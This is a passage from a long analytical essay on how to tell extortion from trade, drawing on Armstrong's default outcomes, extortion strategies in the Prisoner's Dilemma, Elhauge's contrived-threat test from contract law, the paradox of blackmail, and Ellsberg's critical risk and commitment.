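In most of Armstrong's examples, the parties can't agree on the default. In 1962 the Soviet Union began stationing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal. The Americans saw the default as a Cuba without nuclear missiles. On this view, removing the missiles would only return the Soviets to the default, so the American demand wasn't extortion. The Soviets thought that, by default, countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Removing the missiles would then leave the Soviets worse off than the default, and war would be much worse still,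 so the Americans were extorting a concession.

Armstrong suggests that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war. A threat of war can't make anyone worse off than that default, so practically nothing could count as extortion any more. This result is odd, because the demands had become more frightening, but it follows directly from measuring harm against what is about to happen.

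In a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong distinguishes extortion from brinkmanship, meaning a threat to wreck a deal, and hurt the other party, unless they offer better terms. He thinks the two were much the same in the Cold War, because the superpowers had no clear default outcome and neither could leave the contest.

Pay disputes produce a similar disagreement with less at stake. Suppose management wants to cut wages and the union threatens to strike. The union can point to the company's long-standing policy of decent pay. If the old wage is the default, the strike threat only defends it, and a threat by management to lock the workers out unless they accept the cut would be extortion. Management can answer that the company normally makes a profit, and that pay should be expected to fall in a declining industry. If lower pay is the default, the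 union is the one threatening to push the other side below it. Armstrong adds that once the two sides have reached the outline of an understanding, it isn't clear whether that becomes the default for the rest of the talks. If it does, a party that returns to its original demand may be making an extortionate threat.

In another of Armstrong's cases, one person has food and another has water, and both will die unless they trade. Suppose the one with the water demands nearly all the food. If the default is that both die, any trade that keeps them alive is an improvement, so no such trade could be extortionate. If the default is that they trade at least enough for both to survive, refusing to share the water threatens the other person with something much worse than the default. Armstrong asks whether a situation that will never realistically happen can be a default. In bargaining theory, the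 disagreement point often never occurs, since it is used to show how much each side would lose without a deal. But that doesn't mean the person with the food should regard death as his normal position and be grateful for any improvement.

The discussion below *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* has a commercial version of this case. A reader asked about a dominant buyer, such as Walmart, that deals only with suppliers who offer cut-rate prices. The answer was that this is closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible customer will go out of business if that customer won't buy. The reader objected that Walmart loses nothing by refusing if it can find another adequate supplier. The reply gave an example in which no supplier will go below $10 and investigating each one costs Walmart $1. If Walmart turns down an offer of $10.50, a replacement will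 cost it at least $11, so it gives up at least 50 cents to gain a reputation for toughness.

These numbers show that Walmart, like the car buyer, would prefer for its own sake not to carry out the threat. They don't show that the supplier has any claim to be in business. Walmart is threatening to ruin the supplier if the supplier's default is to keep selling at a normal profit, but offering it a poor deal if the default is to have no customer.

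Negotiators know that the default matters, so they try to change it. Armstrong imagines one who says he has no objection to the proposed terms but isn't sure he can control his army when it arrives, and another who says he needs some concession because his president is crazy. Both present the harm as the default outcome, which the other side can help prevent. If the other side believes this, it will mistake the threat for a warning.

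### Whether dependence on norms is a defect

Custom, law and earlier agreements mostly determined the default in these cases. Armstrong accepts this, and he thinks the clearest extortions also violate a norm or someone's trust.

If we only want to know what people mean by "extortion", I would be a mistake to count this against the definition.

The union and the management accuse each other of extortion because they disagree about what the company normally owes its workers, and a definition based on payoffs alone would miss that disagreement. Under this definition, extortion can also serve a good cause. Armstrong notes that someone can extort fair treatment, and that many boycotts of the civil rights movement would count as extortion under some choices of default outcome.

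The dependence on norms is a bigger problem for someone who wants to follow a rule such as "refuse extortion". A target can't apply the rule until he has chosen a default. If two parties follow it with different defaults, both may refuse, and the strike goes ahead with each side believing it is resisting extortion. Armstrong answers that having a default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations and behaviour once they know what it is. This is plausible as far as deterrence goes. If everyone in the car trade treats a handshake as final, the buyer can predict that the seller will refuse his demand for another $1,000 off, so he has less reason to make it.

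But a well-known default can still be terrible, as in Nozick's example of a slave who is beaten every day. A default based on custom favours whoever had the power to establish the custom.

Another approach, borrowed from the economics of property rights, chooses the default that the parties would have agreed on anyway, so that they don't have to negotiate. If everyone could predict that the missiles would have to leave Cuba, the default could be a Cuba without missiles. Often nobody can predict the agreement, however, and in 1962 the American missiles in Turkey were a precedent for letting the missiles in Cuba stay.

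### Other technical meanings of "extortion"

Game theorists also use "extortion" in ways that don't match either Armstrong's definition or Baumann's. The best-known use comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes William Press and Freeman Dyson's discovery that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average scores.

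An extortionate strategy uses this to take a larger share of whatever the players gain over mutual defection. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) gives the condition, in which *P* is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is the "extortion factor":

extortioner's score − *P* = χ × (opponent's score − *P*)

One such strategy appears in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019). The extortioner cooperates with probability 8/9 if both players cooperated in the previous round, 1/2 if only she did, 1/3 if only her opponent did, and 0 if neither did. With the usual payoffs, χ is 2. Against an opponent who always cooperates, she cooperates three-quarters of the time and averages 3.5 per round to the opponent's 2.25, so she gains 2.5 over mutual defection and the opponent gains 1.25. If the opponent always defects, both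 soon get only 1 per round. The opponent therefore does better by cooperating, even though the extortioner gains twice as much.

If mutual defection is the default, the extortioner is driving a hard bargain over a surplus, which isn't extortion in Armstrong's sense because the opponent gets 2.25 instead of 1. It becomes extortion if the default is mutual cooperation, since the opponent then gets 2.25 instead of 3 and faces 1 for resisting. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, more than half of the extortionate computer programs that played against people eventually averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that when random errors affect the game, no strategy can enforce a multiplied share measured from mutual defection, and an extortioner has to settle for a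 higher baseline.

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) uses "extortion" more broadly. Players make binding commitments in a fixed order, and an "extortion" is a set of commitments in which each player's commitment is optimal given the earlier ones. In one of the paper's games, the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right, with the row player's payoff listed first.

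| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, the column player always does better by choosing left, so the row player chooses top and each gets 2. If the column player can first commit to answering top with right and bottom with left, the row player gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom. He chooses bottom, and the column player gets 3. With the original outcome as the default, this meets all of Armstrong's conditions. But Harrenstein and colleagues don't use a default, and they show that every finite game has an extortion in their sense for every order of play. This includes games in which both players like the same outcome best, where the first player's optimal commitment is to help bring it about.

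Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, study threats to reward somebody. They start from a game in which both players have an obvious best choice and each ends up with 10. An outsider tells the row player to hand over 2, or the outsider will pay the column player 3 for playing left. The column player would then switch to left, leaving the row player with 6, so he does better to hand over the 2 and keep 8. The outsider could have demanded anything up to 4. Ramírez and colleagues calculate that 56.25% of two-player, two-choice games, classified by how the players rank the outcomes, are open to this scheme.

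They call the scheme non-coercive because the outsider threatens to give a reward instead of a punishment, but it meets Armstrong's conditions for extortion. The row player ends up with less than his original 10 whether he pays or refuses. The outsider would lose 3 by carrying out the threat, so the commitment has to be binding.

An earlier paper, *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023), has a variant in which the threatener gains from carrying out her threat. The players again start with 10 each, and the column player tells the row player to give her 3, or else she will give him 2 whenever he plays top. If he refuses, the gift leads him to play top, she changes her own choice in response, and he ends up with 6 while she gets 12. Paying leaves him with 7 and her with 13, so he pays. But because she would get more than her original 10 even if he refused, the threat does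 not meet Armstrong's conditions, and Schelling would call it a warning. The paper also applies its general scheme, with an outsider making the demand, to a government that offers a manufacturer a choice between paying a tax and receiving a subsidy to produce less, and to a dominant firm that demands a fee from a smaller rival. It describes only the firm's proposal as extortion, although the two proposals have the same form and can have the same payoffs.

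## Defining extortion by what would happen without the threat

A woman can't sleep because the man next door is playing loud music. She goes round to complain, and he says he will turn it down for $10. In one version, he is apologetic and explains that he loves his music loud, hadn't realised it bothered her, and that $10 would make up for losing it. In the other, he admits that he doesn't care for the music and plays it so that people will pay him to stop.

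Her payoffs are the same in both versions, because she can either pay $10 for a quiet night or pay nothing and lie awake. Most people would still call the first proposal a trade and the second extortion. The difference is what each man would have done if he couldn't ask for money. The music lover would have played anyway, so the chance to buy quiet helps her. The other man would have had no reason to play, so she would have slept without paying.

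In Armstrong's examples, the default came mostly from custom, law or earlier agreement. The example of the two neighbours suggests finding it instead by predicting what the speaker would have done if threats had been impossible.

### Contrived threats and uncontrived warnings

The most developed test of this kind comes from contract law. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, calls a threat contrived if the threatened action would not have occurred had no threat been possible. If the action would have occurred anyway, the statement is an uncontrived warning. He wants to explain why courts enforce some agreements made under threat of a lawful act, such as ending a contract or publishing a photograph, and refuse to enforce others. A threat to shoot someone raises no puzzle for him, because the shooting is already illegal.

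A threat is contrived if the person making it would otherwise have left the target alone, whatever her wording or motive. Even a threat made for the target's own good can be contrived. Having no other reason to do the harm is strong evidence, but not proof, that she wouldn't have done it without the threat. A contrived threat needn't be a bluff, because making a threat can give someone new reasons to carry it out.

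We can rarely observe what would happen if nobody could make the threat, but Elhauge describes one case that comes close. In 2010 the US Congress passed a law to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and threatened to withdraw all existing Medicaid money from states that refused to take part. The Supreme Court struck the threat down. Congress could then have abolished the existing programme if it preferred no Medicaid to an unexpanded one. It did not try to, even though it had become more conservative, so the threat was very probably contrived. The Court did let Congress withhold the new money from states that refused the expansion. Congress had offered that money only to get the expansion, and would not have provided it otherwise.

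### The proof

Elhauge argues that banning contrived threats would benefit both parties to a contract, while banning uncontrived warnings would hurt both. Suppose a builder has agreed to refit a shop, and halfway through the job she says she will walk off unless the shopkeeper pays her another $5,000. The table shows what each gains from the whole arrangement, in thousands of dollars.

| How the job ends | Shopkeeper | Builder, if her costs are as expected | Builder, if her costs have risen |
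|---|---|---|---|
| She finishes at the original price | 30 | 10 | −6 |
| He pays $5,000 more and she finishes | 25 | 15 | −1 |
| She walks off | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The shopkeeper likes the original contract best, then the modified one, and the builder's departure least. If a court would fully compensate him for her departure, he wouldn't mind it and wouldn't pay to prevent it, so the problem arises only because legal remedies are usually incomplete. The builder likes the modified contract best in both columns. If her costs are as expected, she would rather finish at the old price than leave, so her threat is contrived. If they have risen, she would rather leave, so she is giving a warning.

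Elhauge takes the warning first.

1. Suppose courts refuse to enforce the modified contract. The builder prefers leaving to finishing at the old price, so she leaves.
2. Both of them would have preferred the modified contract to this. The shopkeeper ends up with 5 instead of 25, and the builder with −2 instead of −1.
3. The refusal also hurts them in advance. A shopkeeper who knows that he can save a failing job by paying a little more has less to fear from signing, so he will agree to better terms at the start.

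The shopkeeper got 25, which may be less than the 30 they were entitled to. Elhauge argues that 30 is no longer available, so the choice is between 25 and 5.

The argument about contrived threats is longer.

1. Suppose again that courts refuse to enforce the modified contract. The builder now prefers finishing to leaving, so she finishes, and the shopkeeper keeps 30 instead of 25.
2. This costs the builder $5,000 once the job is under way. The remaining steps argue that she would still have welcomed the ban when she signed.
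3. Some contrived threats produce changes that cost the target more than they bring the threatener. Customers who expect such threats will insist on a lower price beforehand or rely less on the contract, and they may make threats of their own.
4. Other changes bring the threatener more than they cost the target, but she can get those without a threat. If a change is worth $8,000 to the builder and costs the shopkeeper $3,000, she can offer him $5,000 to agree to it.
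5. Some contrived threats fail. If the shopkeeper wrongly thinks she is bluffing, she leaves and both lose. If he is right, they have quarrelled for nothing.

So a ban would prevent some harmful changes and some walkouts, and no change that both parties could have agreed on.

The builder's $5,000 falls between the third and fourth steps, because just transferring money leaves their combined gain at 40. The case against it has to rest on the caution, counter-threats and failed threats that come with the practice. The argument also assumes that the parties made a bargain before the threat. Alice and Bob never did, so Bob couldn't have allowed for the risk of her button in an earlier price, and a ban on her demand would cost her $1,000. She would welcome the ban in advance only if she might equally have been the target. Bob is better off without the threat whether or not they had a contract.

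The size of the demand matters too. If her costs have risen, the builder would finish for anything over $4,000. A demand for $15,000 would still succeed, because the shopkeeper would rather have $15,000 than $5,000, but most of that demand would be contrived. Elhauge finds the same idea in an illustration from the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. After the price of metal rose, a supplier of castings demanded 75 cents apiece instead of the agreed 50. Rivals with the same metal costs sold them for 55 cents, though with months of delay. A threat to stop supplying for less than 55 cents could have been a warning, but the demand for 75 was improper.

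Courts also have to guess what would have happened without the threat, and people can exploit this. A builder might claim to be so angry that she would walk off the job at a loss whatever anyone offered her. If that were true, and she hadn't worked herself up in order to make the threat, her threat would be uncontrived. Elhauge still thinks courts are right to ask for an objective reason, because people can easily fake anger or cultivate it to support a threat. He accepts that this will sometimes void an agreement that followed a sincere warning.

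### Where Elhauge departs from Nozick and Schelling

Because Nozick let morality help set the baseline, he counted some uncontrived warnings as threats. Elhauge objects that Nozick never says what is "morally required", and that condemning these warnings leads to more of the immoral conduct. If the law stopped the slave owner from offering to skip a beating, he would beat the slave as usual. If the beating is wrong, Elhauge would penalise it more heavily and not penalise the proposal that might prevent it.

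I think this is persuasive about a single exchange.

It is weaker if the owner continues the beatings partly because he has learned he can sell relief from them, since the beatings are then themselves contrived.

Elhauge also criticises Nozick for sometimes measuring harm against what the target expected before hearing the threat. Almost everyone who receives a threat to break a contract had expected the other side to keep it. The shopkeeper therefore faces a threat by that baseline even if rising costs have made it impossible for the builder to finish without a loss. Elhauge and Nozick disagree, third, about threats that leave the target better off than he would otherwise have been. Nozick treats these as offers, but Elhauge replies that anyone who really believed the target would prefer the change could just propose it.

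Schelling looks only at what the speaker would want immediately before making the statement, so Alice's letter counted as a warning once she had wired the button to go off at noon. Elhauge goes further back and counts the wiring, the letter and any explosion as contrived, because Alice wouldn't have wired the button if she had been unable to write to Bob. Elhauge acknowledges that Schelling was studying which threats work and wasn't proposing a rule for courts. Schelling's definition is still more useful for predicting whether the button will go off at noon.

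Two other law professors, Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar, would let courts enforce an agreement whenever the threat behind it was credible. They reason that voiding the agreement only leaves the target to suffer the threatened harm. Elhauge replies that this assumes the threat has already been made, when the purpose of voiding the agreement is to stop people from making such threats. He also finds the test circular, a problem Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar had partly noticed themselves. Suppose a builder would lose money by walking off a job, and would do it only to gain a reputation that helps her win future concessions. Her threat is credible if and only if courts enforce those concessions, so the test would support a court's decision whether it enforced them or not.

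### When nobody knows the alternative

In 1849 three whaling ships found a fourth stranded on rocks in the Arctic, just before winter, and bought its oil for very little. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. The buyers correctly pointed out that the stranded ship was better off than if they had sailed away. But salvage law set a default price for rescued cargo, and the Court found that the buyers would have made a good profit at that price. On Elhauge's reading, they would have taken the oil anyway if they had been unable to threaten to leave it, so their threat was contrived.

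The whalers had come across the wreck by luck. Elhauge also considers ships that search the seas for wrecks as a business. If the default price doesn't cover the cost of searching, a crew that couldn't demand more would never have set out, so its demand for more is an uncontrived warning. This seems sensible, but it shows that the answer depends on when we imagine threats becoming impossible. If they become impossible only once the crew sights the wreck, the demand is contrived, because the crew has already paid for the search by then.

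The test is inconclusive when two people bargain over a surplus and neither has a comparable alternative. In the car sale, the seller would have accepted anything over $6,000 if she couldn't hold out for more, and the buyer would have paid anything under $10,000 if he couldn't threaten to leave, so her insistence on $8,000 and his on $7,000 are both contrived. Elhauge accepts that such negotiations inevitably involve contrived threats on both sides. Courts enforce the deal because both sides gain from it and neither has a better claim to cancel it.

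### Blackmail

A photographer lawfully takes a compromising picture of an actress. He is free to publish it, sell it to a magazine or throw it away. But if he tells her that he will publish it unless she pays him, he commits blackmail. The maximum sentence in England and Wales is 14 years, according to Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a blog that surveyed theories of blackmail. This is puzzling because he may lawfully do what he threatens to do, and people may generally take money for not doing something they have a right to do. Philosophical Disquisitions asks whether there is any good reason to punish someone for combining the two.

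Verdict's *What's Wrong with Blackmail?* (2019) puts the puzzle in terms of power. Someone with the greater power to release photos should presumably also have the lesser power to give the person in them a choice. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) describes a conflict between popular intuition and reasoning. Selling silence to a celebrity is intuitively a standard example of a crime, but reasoning suggests nothing is wrong with being paid for information one could lawfully have sold.

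The law also permits much that looks like blackmail. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, gives the example of a man who threatens to sell his house to someone his neighbour dislikes unless the neighbour pays him $10,000. Inforrm (2012), a media law blog, compares a demand for money to keep quiet about someone's affairs with an offer to settle a lawsuit that would reveal them, and with the ultimatum "If you don't stop cheating on your wife, I'll tell her about it". The settlement offer is common and generally legal, and the ultimatum probably is too.

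Elhauge's solution is that blackmail can do harm in two ways, depending on what the blackmailer would otherwise have done. If no magazine wants the picture, and the photographer would throw it away if he couldn't approach the actress, his threat is contrived. If the law stops him making it, she keeps her money and the picture stays private, so the public learns no less than it would have anyway. The law also removes his reason to spend time and money collecting embarrassing material just to transfer wealth to himself. Elhauge thinks threats are usually contrived when disclosure wouldn't significantly benefit the person making them, because documenting a secret convincingly takes some effort and disclosing it risks a libel suit.

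Suppose a magazine has offered him $20,000, and he would certainly accept if he couldn't approach the actress. She would rather pay him $25,000 than see the picture in print. His proposal is a warning, and they both gain from the deal. Only the readers who would have seen the picture lose. Elhauge's own example is an investigative reporter who would otherwise have published her findings. Whether courts should void such a deal depends on how much weight to give to the people who don't get the information. If the picture shows the actress driving away from an accident she caused, the public's interest in catching offenders outweighs the interests of both parties. If it shows her kissing someone else's husband, the public's interest is much weaker, and general contract law doesn't condemn the deal.

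The cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside. CounterPunch (2003) described a dispute in which a photographer's lawyers approached an actress before he put old topless pictures of her on the market. If the seller would have gone to market anyway, an approach like that gives the subject a chance to outbid other buyers. If the talk of selling is meant only to frighten her, the threat is contrived. It is harder to classify a photographer who spends weeks following someone to get a picture. Once he has it, he might well sell it, but if no magazine would have paid enough to cover those weeks, he would never have taken it without the prospect of making a threat.

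Elhauge uses this difficulty to help explain why criminal statutes often also cover warnings about trivial secrets. If they made an exception for people who would have published anyway, every blackmailer would claim it. The difficulty may also explain why nobody prosecutes litigants who settle for money and agree to keep quiet. They have already collected the information for the case, and they usually dislike each other enough to enjoy revealing it, so their threats to disclose are more likely than most to be sincere.

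Richard Epstein, another law professor, proposed a rival theory that legal blackmail would promote fraud and other crimes, as Philosophical Disquisitions summarises it. Elhauge classes this as a theory about third parties, and says such theories can't explain why contrived blackmail is always unlawful, because contrived blackmail doesn't change what third parties learn. That reply seems too quick, because if people could openly make a living from legal blackmail, they might commit fraud or other crimes to get secrets they would never have published. A court applying Epstein's theory also wouldn't have to predict what a particular blackmailer would have done. But the theory depends on an empirical claim about how much crime legal blackmail would create, while Elhauge can explain what is wrong with the threat to the actress even if nobody commits another crime.

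The legal scholar Wendy Gordon denies that there is a paradox. She argues that a "central case" of blackmail is wrong under several moral theories, and that recognizing this should make the borderline cases easier to handle.

The unfaithful husband is one of the borderline cases. Someone who threatens to tell his wife unless he stops cheating may have no wish to tell her and may make the threat only to influence him. That threat is contrived, but many people would think it acceptable or even kind. Elhauge is explaining when courts should refuse to enforce agreements, so he doesn't have to condemn it. But a general definition of extortion based on whether a threat is contrived would also need to consider what the speaker is demanding and whether she is entitled to it.

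### Being known as someone who pays

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a simpler way to distinguish extortion from trade. You are worse off if other people expect you to pay extortionists, but better off if they expect you to pay your trading partners. He thinks this could serve as a definition, though perhaps not the best one.

If a man is known to pay $5 for a hamburger, a nearby café will have one ready for him. The owner of a storage building has a reason to lock the same man's unit if the owner expects him to pay $60 for access to his own belongings. Once he is hungry or locked out, the man may be right to pay in either case. The cases differ in what his reputation for paying leads other people to do beforehand.

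One objection to Christiano's distinction is that people pay only when paying looks better than not paying, so giving in to a threat is like carrying an umbrella. He answers that threats can depend on who gives in, while rain doesn't depend on who carries an umbrella, which is the same difference as between Alice and the flooding river. He also accepts that the line is blurry. For example, it's hard to classify a barista who takes a little less care over coffee for customers who don't tip, because tips may encourage both good service for those who tip and neglect of those who don't.

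Elhauge's counterfactual concerns one threatener, while Christiano's concerns everyone who might deal with the target, so they can give different answers. The music lover would have played his music anyway, so his proposal is uncontrived. But if the woman next door becomes known for paying $10 a night for quiet, her other neighbours may start playing loud music to get paid too. She may be worse off overall because people expect her to pay, even though the music lover was sincere. Similarly, an actress who always outbids the magazines gets a fair deal from each photographer who has a real offer, but she may attract photographers who would otherwise have followed someone else.

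This makes Christiano's distinction better suited to choosing a policy, but harder to apply to a single proposal. The target has to predict what this speaker would have done, who else will hear about the payment, and what they will do.

### Harm aimed at what the target minds

Readers of *Planecrash*, a long work of online fiction that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote, attribute to it a third test, in which a threat is a harm that someone would do only because the victim minds it. Suppose an engineer routes a road through a man's house because that is the shortest way. She isn't threatening him, because she would have chosen the same route if he didn't mind. But if the shortest way goes around the house, and she routes the road through it because he would be upset enough to pay, she is threatening him.

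The fiction supports this definition only loosely. Readers often cite a scene in which Keltham, a visitor from an imaginary society called dath ilan, tells a parable about losing one's shoes or having an arm broken. In the discussion of *Rational actors don't respond to threats*, one reader disputes the common view that Keltham correctly shows it is never rational to give in to a threat. The reader argues that the decision is more complicated than comparing the shoes with the arm, and that the characters are actually discussing how teachers punish students, which is reinforcement rather than a threat. Another passage, on criminal law, describes it as foolish and dangerous to build a society that would stop working if people behaved more rationally. Readers infer that locking up a killer is different from a punishment that achieves nothing unless people fear it. The formula about what the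 victim minds is the readers' reconstruction. Some also point out that the characters speak through an imperfect translation, so "threat" may only approximate the concept Keltham has in mind.

The reconstruction still works as a separate test. In Elhauge's test, we suppose that the speaker can't make a threat, and in this one, we suppose that the target doesn't care about the harm. The two usually give the same result, because an extortionist has no use for a harm that the target doesn't mind. They differ when the speaker is spiteful. Suppose Alice hates Bob and would gladly pay $500 to see him ruined. She would press the button whether or not she could talk to him, so by Elhauge's test her demand is an uncontrived warning. But she would press it only because losing the money would hurt him, so by the reconstruction the harm is targeted.

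Ordinary predators are a problem for both tests. Bandits tell farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. If the bandits would gladly kill the farmers and take all the wheat, they aren't making a threat in either technical sense, because they want the wheat and the farmers are in the way. If they would rather not fight, their demand is a threat. Farmers who refuse only threats will therefore give wheat to the more murderous bandits, which gives the other bandits good reason to look equally murderous.

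### The tests side by side

The table shows how the three tests apply to the earlier cases and to two new ones, a lender's notice and a deterrent threat. The last column shows whether the speaker would do the harm only because the target minds it.

| Case | Elhauge | Christiano: effect on the target of being expected to give in | Targeted harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands $1,000 or she will press the button | Contrived | Worse off | Yes |
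| Neighbour who loves loud music asks $10 for quiet | Uncontrived | Better off, unless it attracts imitators | No |
| Neighbour who plays music to be paid asks $10 for quiet | Contrived | Worse off | Yes |
| Lender will repossess a car unless the borrower catches up | Uncontrived, if the car is worth repossessing | Better off, because people will lend to him | No |
| Buyer will leave unless he gets the $7,500 price he can get elsewhere | Uncontrived | Better off | No |
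| Buyer who would rather pay $8,000 says he will leave unless he gets $7,000 | No answer | Depends on the comparison | Yes |
| State will retaliate if an aggressor invades | Contrived | Worse off, unless peace is the baseline | Yes |

The tests agree on Alice and on the neighbour who plays music to be paid. They also classify the music lover as trading, if we ignore the risk of imitators.

The lender's case is simple only if repossession pays for itself. Suppose the borrower has put up an old sofa that would cost more to collect than it would sell for, and the lender threatens to take it because the borrower would hate to lose it. The harm is targeted, and it looks contrived if we start from the missed payment. But the borrower is still better off for being someone whom lenders expect to repay, since otherwise he wouldn't have got the loan. Elhauge could reach the same answer by starting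 earlier, as he did with the ships that search for wrecks, because a lender who could never threaten to take anything might not have lent the money. The lender might also have repossessed the sofa to keep other borrowers honest, which again raises the question of how much of the world to change when we imagine it without threats.

Christiano's test gives no answer about the haggling buyer until we specify what buyers would otherwise expect of the seller. She is better off if buyers expect her to accept $7,000 than if they expect her never to sell, but worse off than if they expect her to hold out for $8,000. The harm does count as targeted, since the buyer would leave only because the seller would mind losing the sale, so this test is as harsh on hagglers as Baumann's.

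The threat to retaliate is the most awkward case. Suppose one state could gain 10 by invading another, and the defender says it will respond by bombing the invader's capital, causing a loss of 30. The bombing wouldn't recover any territory, and the defender would lose money and lives by carrying it out. If it couldn't announce the policy in advance, it would have no reason to bomb anyone after losing, apart from anger or a reputation to protect. So the threat is contrived in the same way as Alice's. (Fighting at the border is different, because a defender would do that anyway to keep the territory.) The harm is also targeted, since the defender chose the capital because the invader cares about it.

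Christiano's test gives the same result from the aggressor's side. If others expect the aggressor to give in to threats, the defender makes one, and the aggressor doesn't invade and gains nothing. If they expect it to ignore threats, the defender has no reason to make one, and the aggressor invades and gains 10. The aggressor is 10 worse off if it is known to give in, so by the test alone it is the victim of extortion.

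To avoid this result we need a baseline. If we measure from a world in which nobody invades, an aggressor that gives in ends up with 0, the same as it would have had in that world, so the threat takes nothing from it. Bob ends up $1,000 below his baseline. This agrees with most people's judgement, but it depends on our own judgement that peace is the right baseline. The same problem arises when a flatmate who has always done all the cleaning says she will stop unless the other does his half. He would have been better off if she had known he would never give in, and whether she is extorting anything depends on whether we measure from her doing all the cleaning or from an equal split.

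A commenter on *review planecrash* raises this problem, noting that one party's commitment to deter may look to the other like a threat. The reply is that refusing threats means making sure the other player can't expect to gain more than a fair share by making them. If both players do this, each is only protecting itself. *Planecrash* needs a similar rule, because readers note that its characters will refuse an unfair division of money, at a cost to both sides, without regarding the refusal as a threat. Fairness rules out Alice's claim to Bob's savings, but it doesn't help much when the aggressor sincerely believes that the territory was stolen from it a generation ago, because the two states will then judge the same threat by different views of who owns the territory.

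## When an extortionate threat is credible and profitable

A target who is sure he faces extortion still has to guess what the threatener will do if he refuses. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells a case from one of Ellsberg's 1959 lectures. A grey-haired woman pushed a note through a New York bank teller's window. It said that she had acid in a glass and two men in the bank, and that she would throw the acid in his face unless he filled a bag with cash. The teller could see a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge, and he handed over $3,420. Just outside, the woman dropped the bag, and when somebody tried to give it back, she ran away.

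The teller had to consider how bad the punishment would be and how likely she was to carry it out. Casselman puts illustrative numbers on the damage to the victim: 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she punishes him. If the chance of punishment is *p*, resisting costs him 100 × *p* on average, so he should comply when *p* is above 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In general,

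critical risk = cost of complying ÷ cost of being punished

with both costs measured from the outcome in which the threatener backs down. Bob's critical risk is 1,000/10,000, the same 10% threshold as before. The teller's was probably far lower, since the money belonged to the bank and the face was his own.

The same formula limits what Alice can ask for. If Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that she will press, he will pay at most $2,000. He should also consider what might happen after he pays. If he expects a first payment to lead to a second demand for $1,000, the cost of complying doubles and so does his critical risk. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that she will press the button even after he pays, paying is worth $8,100 to him on average, and he should pay only if the chance of her pressing after a refusal is above 19%.

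### Binding oneself

Pressing the button would cost Alice $500, so Bob has little reason to think the chance that she'll press it is anywhere near 10%. Ellsberg described four ways for a threatener to raise the victim's estimate. She can bind herself irrevocably to carry out the threat, put up something she forfeits if she doesn't, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for her, or appear irrational (or actually be irrational, as Hitler was).

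A forfeit is the simplest of these. Suppose Alice promises to pay an accomplice $600 if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button, and the accomplice can make her pay. If Bob refuses, she loses $500 by pressing and $600 by not pressing, so she presses. Bob can predict this, so he pays her, and she loses neither amount.

Bob could try the same thing, but he would need a much larger forfeit. If Alice is sure to press, refusing costs him $10,000, so refusing is cheaper only if he would forfeit more than $9,000 by paying. That $9,000 is all he would have left after meeting her demand. If both commit themselves before hearing about the other's commitment, he refuses, she presses, and he loses the full $10,000.

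The University of Helsinki lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* describe gentler versions of the same tactic. Union leaders can announce that they will resign if they don't win a raise of two euros, and a seller can hire an agent who gets a bonus only for selling at the full price. The first party to announce a commitment wins, and then has an interest in cutting off communication before the other party can announce one. If a buyer and a seller publicly commit to incompatible prices at the same time, they can't trade.

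In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann finds no obvious solution to this problem even when the two agents can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and never make the threat, but the target might just as well foresee that the threatener has committed herself, and pay. He also mentions an argument that when one party predicts better than the other, the worse predictor gains, because it can make commitments knowing that the better predictor will take them into account.

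### Anger

Alice doesn't need a forfeit if being refused makes her angry enough. In the sharing game described earlier, Dufwenberg and colleagues measure a player's frustration by the gap between the payoff she expected and the best she can still get. Her utility is then

own money − θ × frustration × other player's money

where θ measures how much she wants to take out her frustration on the other player. If the second player expected $13 and can now get at most $3, her frustration is 10. Accepting the grab leaves the first player with $17, so accepting is worth 3 − 170θ to her, while punishing is worth 0. She punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If she had expected the grab all along, she would feel no frustration and would accept, whatever her θ. This is how the message can matter. If the first player believes her threat, and she believes that he does, she expects him to share,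 and a grab then frustrates her more.

The formula also applies to Alice. If she was sure Bob would pay, she expected to have $11,000 and can now have at most $10,000, so her frustration is 1,000. Leaving Bob with his $10,000 lowers her utility by 10,000,000 × θ, and pressing the button costs her only $500, so she presses if θ is above 1/20,000. Even a slight taste for revenge would be enough, because pressing the button costs her little compared with the damage it does to Bob.

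Relying on this figure would be rash, because the experiment tested threats that deterred a grab. Someone who never had a claim to the money may not feel cheated in the same way when she doesn't get it. The model also implies that if Alice never expected Bob to pay, his refusal doesn't frustrate her. She is then back to comparing $9,500 with $10,000, which favours targets like Bob.

### Payments without commitment

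*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) considers a calm threatener who can't commit to doing the harm after a refusal or to holding back after a payment. It assumes that she can carry out the threat only once. If doing so would leave her even slightly worse off, she gets no money, because after a refusal she does better by doing nothing.

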